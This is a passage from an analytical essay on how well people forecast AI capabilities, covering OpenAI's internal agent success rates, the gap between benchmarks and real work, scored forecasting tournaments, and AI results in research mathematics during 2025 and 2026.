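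Toner's talk offers a more systematic way to guess. She suggests paying attention to the order in which abilities arrive, and expects them to stay uneven for four reasons. First, some results are easier to check than others. Second, some jobs have all their context in a form that can be pasted into a model, as a program's code can, while others depend on knowing which document is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Third, people in some settings try to make the model fail, and fourth, some work is physical.

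The games and the freelance projects are alike on most of these points. Both take place on a computer, nobody is sabotaging the model, and a freelancer's brief usually contains much of the context. The main difference is that the games' results are easier to check, so Toner's list correctly suggests that models would do better at the games.

Toner's list gives the wrong prediction for her own example, the crossing lines. The answer is easy to check, the whole picture fits into the model's input, there is no adversary and the work is not physical, so the models should have found it easy. Yet they struggled with it while answering half of the doctoral-level questions. Reading a chart meets the same criteria, so the list may be wrong there too. Perhaps few developers had prioritised visual perception, or perhaps the difficulty depends on how the architecture takes in images, which Toner's list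 leaves out. Her reasons also don't indicate when models will manage a task. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to nearly full marks in about 18 months. Anyone using this as a precedent would have expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about three times as long as it did with OpenAI's harness.

### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

Test scores would matter less if developers published how well their models do real work, and two developers have begun to do so. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI released *Research acceleration*, which measures how well its coding agents perform on research tasks from its own staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, then estimated how often the agents completed them without human help.

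| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied much more with the kind of work than with its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. That is a difference of 54 percentage points, whereas doubling the length of a task lowered October's success rate by 11 points. Tasks in the two categories may differ in length, but the difference would have to be enormous to explain the gap by itself.

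Someone who knew only that models are best at programming would probably have guessed the wrong order, because writing inference code is programming, and it is possible to test whether the code runs and how fast. Coding is evidently too broad a category for predicting which coding tasks an agent will finish.

Agents may still be useful for the other 75% of inference tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as failing these tasks, but OpenAI counts only tasks completed without human intervention, so it would exclude one that an agent finished after a single correction from a researcher. OpenAI's staff evidently find the agents valuable. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's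 headcount to keep the agents.

OpenAI also sorted agents' activity by phase of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents did more across the phases between January and August but still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This fits METR's finding that models are weak at judgement, though researchers may prefer to do their own planning.

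OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they assign to agents. Such a change could hide an improvement in the agents. Suppose agents complete 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and researchers assign equal numbers of each, so the overall success rate is 50%. The agents then improve to 90% and 40%, and the researchers respond by giving more routine tasks to older tools and making 80% of their assignments to agents difficult ones. The overall rate is still 50%. The rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

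Google's safety report on its leading model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue against forecasts based on benchmarks. He compares the length of task that agents complete at work with the length expected from test scores, both at 80% success. For the same models, the length expected from tests was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he puts the expected length at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply task lengths at work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

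If Naam is right, many people are misreading METR's chart, which shows the best-known trend in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that those who share the chart often take it to mean that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The direction of Naam's claim is hard to dispute, but the size of the gap between tests and real work is far less certain. METR calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when their work is checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

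Naam's expected lengths are estimates, converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index using the past relationship between scores and time horizons. METR's direct measurements offer a rough check. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. GPT-5's horizon at 50% was about 5.5 times its horizon at 80%, and the same ratio would turn 27 hours at 50% into about five hours at 80%, which is 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Using direct measurements instead of the conversion would therefore change the 33-fold figure only modestly but the 133-fold figure a lot. METR (2026) has put the usual margin of error for its measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

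The choice of 80% also matters a great deal. One can fit METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month by placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, so this rough method seems to measure much the same thing. At 50% success, METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's, a much smaller gap than any of Naam's.

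The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the results, because it is much shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks that determine the curve. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by less than ten minutes.

Real work probably also includes tasks that an agent cannot finish however short they are, for instance because it lacks permission to use a system or because only a colleague knows what the instructions mean. Suppose such tasks make up 15% of the work. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest. With the slope METR found for GPT-5, this would cut the agent's 80% horizon by more than four fifths, but its 50% horizon by only about a third. A manager deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised should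 care about those tasks, although failures on them are due more to the workplace than to how long a task the model can handle.

METR and OpenAI may also measure the length of a task differently. METR's testers are new to a project, and on some tasks they took about ten times as long as the project's own engineers. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, a task it counts as two hours might take one of METR's testers 20. That could explain most of the 12-fold gap at 50% success, but it would explain none of the gap if OpenAI's estimates were for an outsider.

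Ratios of task length can also be misleading. Fithian found that difficulty for models barely rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30. Both of Naam's workplace horizons fall in that range, so a slight improvement might be enough to take an agent from 12 minutes to 30, which would cut the gap from 33-fold to 13-fold. This assumes that research tasks at OpenAI follow the same pattern as METR's tasks, which nobody has tested.

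Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. The March and October curves are consistent with this at 80% reliability, where the horizon grew by about a third in seven months. The horizon grew much faster at 50% reliability, increasing 2.6-fold over the same period, or doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent trend of doubling every 3.6 months but faster than its older trend of every seven months.

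Even the faster rate may be too low, because researchers were giving agents more complex work over the year, according to Help Net Security. To settle this, OpenAI would have to run each new model on a fixed sample of its March tasks. Naam's comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

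## Human forecasts and how they turned out

Naam complains about people who read too much into a chart of test scores. Some of those people, and many of their critics, have also made public forecasts with specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what models have since done.

### Two ways to forecast a task

A forecaster can extrapolate from what models do now and how fast they are improving. Alternatively, she can set current models aside and estimate how hard a task is for a machine from how much training data exists, how easily someone can check the results, how much computation the task needs, and how well evolution equipped people to do it. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that the first method is often better at predicting the pace of progress on tasks that models already do with some competence. He thinks the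 second works much better for tasks they cannot yet do at all.

He supports this with a history of failed extrapolations. In an influential 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Neural networks went on to do many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. From 2012 to 2019, the dominant method was supervised learning, in which a network is trained on labelled examples to predict the label. Some economists therefore started to describe AI systems as "prediction machines", a the description from which few readers would have expected systems that write programs or draw pictures. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were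 among the most prominent abilities of AI systems by 2025.

Erdil thinks economists are still making this mistake. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He took an estimate that language models could affect 20% of tasks (weighted by wages) and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, each about 15% cheaper. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a technology that does today's tasks better, but it leaves out every task that models will learn to do during those ten years.

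Erdil picked these examples to support an argument, and some are stronger than others. Ng was describing AI in 2016 rather than making a forecast, so his table shows what a forecaster would have missed by extrapolating from it. Frey and Osborne were right that being able to measure success matters, but it turned out to matter because it makes reinforcement learning easier.

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and combined this with the falling price of computation to predict human-level AI in 2029. Erdil also reasons from the brain, treating it as proof that a sufficiently good learning algorithm exists. He assumes that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations looking for one, and that they would need at most 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for the computation that evolution could have used. If every power of ten in between is equally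 likely to be the amount needed, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, giving a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The calculation covers all human abilities at once, so it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do a particular task.

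Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, but very little time to refine scientific reasoning. Erdil therefore expected machines to match people at scientific reasoning relatively early and at perception and movement later. An earlier study of which jobs language models could affect had instead treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist automation.

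Erdil's forecast had come true in mathematics by the autumn of 2026, when models were proving results that people had failed to prove for decades. In March of that year, models had still failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, although those games test reasoning as well as perception. But scientific reasoning is a broad category, and models that could prove hard theorems still could not design AI tests that METR found useful.

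This success also doesn't show that Erdil's method is better. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from early 2025, which extrapolated from what models could already do, gave much the same order, with mathematics and programming ahead of fast visual processing. The methods differed mainly on tasks no model could yet do, such as research mathematics.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The longest scored record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate technology, weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitical questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on four AI tests.

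| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters by more. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to be far more widespread.

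Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests how skilled forecasters could make this mistake. On short-term questions about world affairs, predicting that little will change is usually right. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 0% will typically have a better record than one who says 2%, until the catastrophe happens decades later. Forecasters who learned this habit from politics may have carried it over to AI, which was changing fast. Sempere also thinks that forecasters often don't consider the right hypothesis about AI, and that weighing the evidence carefully cannot make up for this. For example, few people foresaw the rise of language models.

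Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that moved slowly, which suited both formulas. The no-change formula would have failed badly on the four AI questions.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran around the end of 2024. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results, and includes the forecasts for January 2026 that Pimpale and colleagues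 made by fitting curves to earlier models.

| Benchmark | Score at the start, including o3 | Median human forecast | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | none | 40.7% |
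| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, they were too low by about 6.5 points on average. Raising those four forecasts by that amount would still have left each one wrong by 6 to 14 points, two too high and two too low. The forecasters therefore misjudged which tasks the models would be relatively good at, as well as how fast the models would improve, even though the tests were well known and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

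Human forecasts and fitted curves were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the human forecasts were far more accurate than the curves. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, but it is well above the expert level of 1, which Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to reach about a year later.

Some respondents explained their SWE-bench Verified forecasts by arguing that coding problems suit reasoning models and that companies train specifically for this test. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly correct and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. On Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This expectation about what companies would publish lowered their forecasts of what models could do.

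The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. They put it at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The weapons estimate was lower partly because that rating had to rise from medium to high, while the other two only had to rise from low to medium. But many respondents also wrongly doubted that models could give useful help to people with only basic training.

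### Forecasts for 2026

Benjamin Todd wrote the 80,000 Hours article whose FrontierMath forecast was several years too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts alongside those of other groups. Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
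|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most of the panel), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

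Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, but only slightly. He reckons that a good rule would have been to expect whatever leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. The review covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it may make people who tend to predict fast progress look more accurate than they are.

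He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't allowed for the S-shaped curve, on which the gain in ability that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to about 18%, not 12%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

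Some changes came no faster than expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. Todd's forecast of $225 billion a year in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest time horizon at 50% success to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She had extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, which gave slightly under 20, and added a little in case the recent, faster pace was real. In March, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had just published a very uncertain estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even at the old doubling time, the horizon would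 grow from there to about 32 hours by December.

Because the estimate was so imprecise, she also looked at individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours on tasks like METR's.

METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's earlier forecast and far below her revised one. This suggests that she changed her forecast too much in response to one measurement of one model, although METR had changed its tasks and the year had some weeks left.

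She also questioned whether the measure would stay meaningful. A bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. If every long project could be split cleanly into such pieces, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any length, and the horizon would no longer show which projects they could finish. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't work completely, since people who understand a whole project make better decisions about its parts.

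### Fast progress that came late, and on different tasks

Some forecasters expected more progress in 2025 than models delivered. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt says he had thought it plausible that greatly expanded reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days, somewhat faster than before, though he thought the speedup might reflect a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

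In response, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. That autumn, he estimated in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that METR's trend implied horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Models reached the three-hour horizon at 80% success in April 2026, eight months early.

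The eight-hour horizon arrived around February 2026, if METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is roughly right. The fast progress Greenblatt had considered therefore came about six months late. Within about a year, his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 fell from 25% to 15% and then rose to just under 30%. The last figure is from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in spring 2026.

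He also found that he had been wrong about which tasks models would get better at. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as those on METR's suite. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. If the horizon on METR's tasks is 12 hours, four times that is 48 hours, and 20 times is 240 hours, or six working weeks.

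Greenblatt realised that an easy way to check the work helps in two ways. Developers can use the check as a reward during training, and an agent can use it while it works. The agent writes tests, runs its program, fixes what fails and repeats, so an early bad decision seldom ruins the project. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 years of work. They completed what looked like three to 12 months of it, though the code was poor. When he had agents do safety research instead, their weak judgement was the main obstacle. Often he could compensate only by having them do far more work than a person would have needed to do.

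Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research put the chance of this at about 6%. Anthropic had not given intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt wrote out what he thought would have to happen first. By September 2026, agents would have to usually complete engineering work at Anthropic that takes people many months. By October or November, they would have to usually finish enormous projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting a major compiler.

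Agents were close to the second milestone by spring, about half a year ahead of this schedule. But if OpenAI's figures are a guide, they were far behind on the first, since OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October. The schedule was too slow for one kind of software work and much too fast for another. It was Greenblatt's reconstruction of what Anthropic might believe, so its errors are not necessarily Anthropic's, and the company's own forecast could still come true.

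### Mathematics as a test of the order

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether anyone foresaw the order in which AI models would gain abilities. In July 2025, models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon, and that the result did not necessarily mean AI would contribute much to research, because contest problems have known answers.

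Progress on research problems looked modest for another year. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) checked five well-known lists of open problems, including Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize problems, and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The papers ranged from number theory to a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use the algorithm in practice soon. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more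 than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

Several earlier forecasts can be compared with these results. Todd cites the median forecast from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made another forecast in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an Epoch AI interview recorded after the 2025 Olympiad.

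| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher | AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | Solved in 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance of this by December 2027 | Solved in 2026 |
| Litt | 15% chance that anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Proved in November 2026 |
| Litt | AI solves no Millennium Prize problem on its own within ten years | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
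| Litt | 25% chance that AI regularly produces papers fit for the top journal, for about $100,000 each, by early 2030 | Probably met in October 2026 |

Whether AI solved a Millennium Prize problem "on its own" depends on how much human help one allows. The last forecast was part of a bet, and the results probably meet the bet's terms. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) judge that at least three of OpenAI's results deserve a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics for people under 40. They estimate very roughly that the computation for a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000.

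Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict anything like this. He did so in July 2025, and Todd reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Litt got the dates wrong but was right to connect models' ability to do long software projects with their ability to do mathematical research. He thought the biggest obstacle to their doing such research was that they could not do tasks that take a person six months, and said he would not be surprised if good mathematics followed once they could do software work on that scale. Greenblatt reported software work of that size in the spring, and the mathematics came in the autumn, so a forecaster who used Litt's condition would have had several months' warning.

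Litt's view of which fields suited AI held up less well. He considered models strong at optimisation and at proving inequalities, where they can write code to explore examples, and "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. Within about a year, two of the most celebrated AI results were in number theory. However, he had warned against reading much into which problems models could solve, because there were only three or four good models to learn from.

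Another expectation was that AI would mainly find counterexamples. Disproving a general claim takes only one counterexample, which a program can often check. The results of summer 2026 seemed to fit this expectation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists two conjectures that were disproved within a week in July, the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

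But the pattern did not last in OpenAI's October release, where only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A forecaster who reasoned from how easy results are to check could have wrongly expected the pattern to last just as easily as one who extended the July results. Proof-checking software makes general proofs checkable too, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof that such software can check.

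The mathematicians also misjudged the order in which results would be proved. Six weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, OpenAI proved a weaker version of it, which rules out exceptions in part of the region where they could have been. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari describing the weaker version as something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought this result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer describes recognising a favourite technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could hardly have been further apart, so someone who judged by subject would not have expected them to be solved together.

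Even an accurate forecast of the overall success rate would have revealed little about which problems the model would solve. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a success rate of roughly 9%. It would have had no reason to try the other 3,600 if it had known in advance which ones the model could solve. The results included 90 from a list of 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so a problem's importance evidently did not mean the model would fail on it. However, OpenAI may have tried harder on famous problems, and one of its most important results did not come from the standard procedure.

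### Wrong about the pace or about the tasks?

Most recorded errors are about pace. Forecasters expected models to get better at FrontierMath, long software tasks and Olympiad problems, but the improvement came sooner than they expected. This happened even to people known for expecting fast progress, such as the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at under 4%. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration, their model may have been less wrong than they think.

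Errors about how fast models improve probably look more common in the record than they are, because organisers usually choose a few existing benchmarks and ask forecasters to predict a score on each. Forecasters can guess too high or too low, but they don't have to say which tasks models will learn first. People who did compare tasks also misjudged how models' abilities would differ between them. Greenblatt misjudged the gap between two kinds of software work by a factor of five, the 421 respondents overestimated progress on one benchmark and underestimated it on another, and Litt expected number theory to lag.

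Cotra's January forecasts are a rare attempt to name tasks in advance. She listed five tasks that she thought models probably would be able to do by the end of 2026, including organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. She also listed five that they probably would not, including organising a wedding and writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch. She expected about one mistake in each list, so a single error doesn't count against her forecasts, but her ordering of the tasks was most visibly wrong about the mathematics paper.

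Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that technical forecasts have been much better than political ones. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. He correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then to act as agents. He was also right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a much larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and he wrongly expected the internet to divide into separate ideological zones. *AI 2027* also did better on technology than on politics. It predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by the middle of 2026, but they still compete with one another.

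Nardo's explanation is that people could forecast technology by taking steady trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, whereas politics and culture have no such trends. The comparison is informal, and most of the successful technical forecasts were about the general kind of system or the scale of training. Hardly any were about which tasks a model would do well. If Nardo's explanation is right, forecasts of particular tasks should be less accurate than forecasts of technology in general but more accurate than forecasts of politics or culture. Task performance depends partly on computation, which follows a trend, and partly on which tasks a few companies decide to work on, which nobody can predict by extending a trend.
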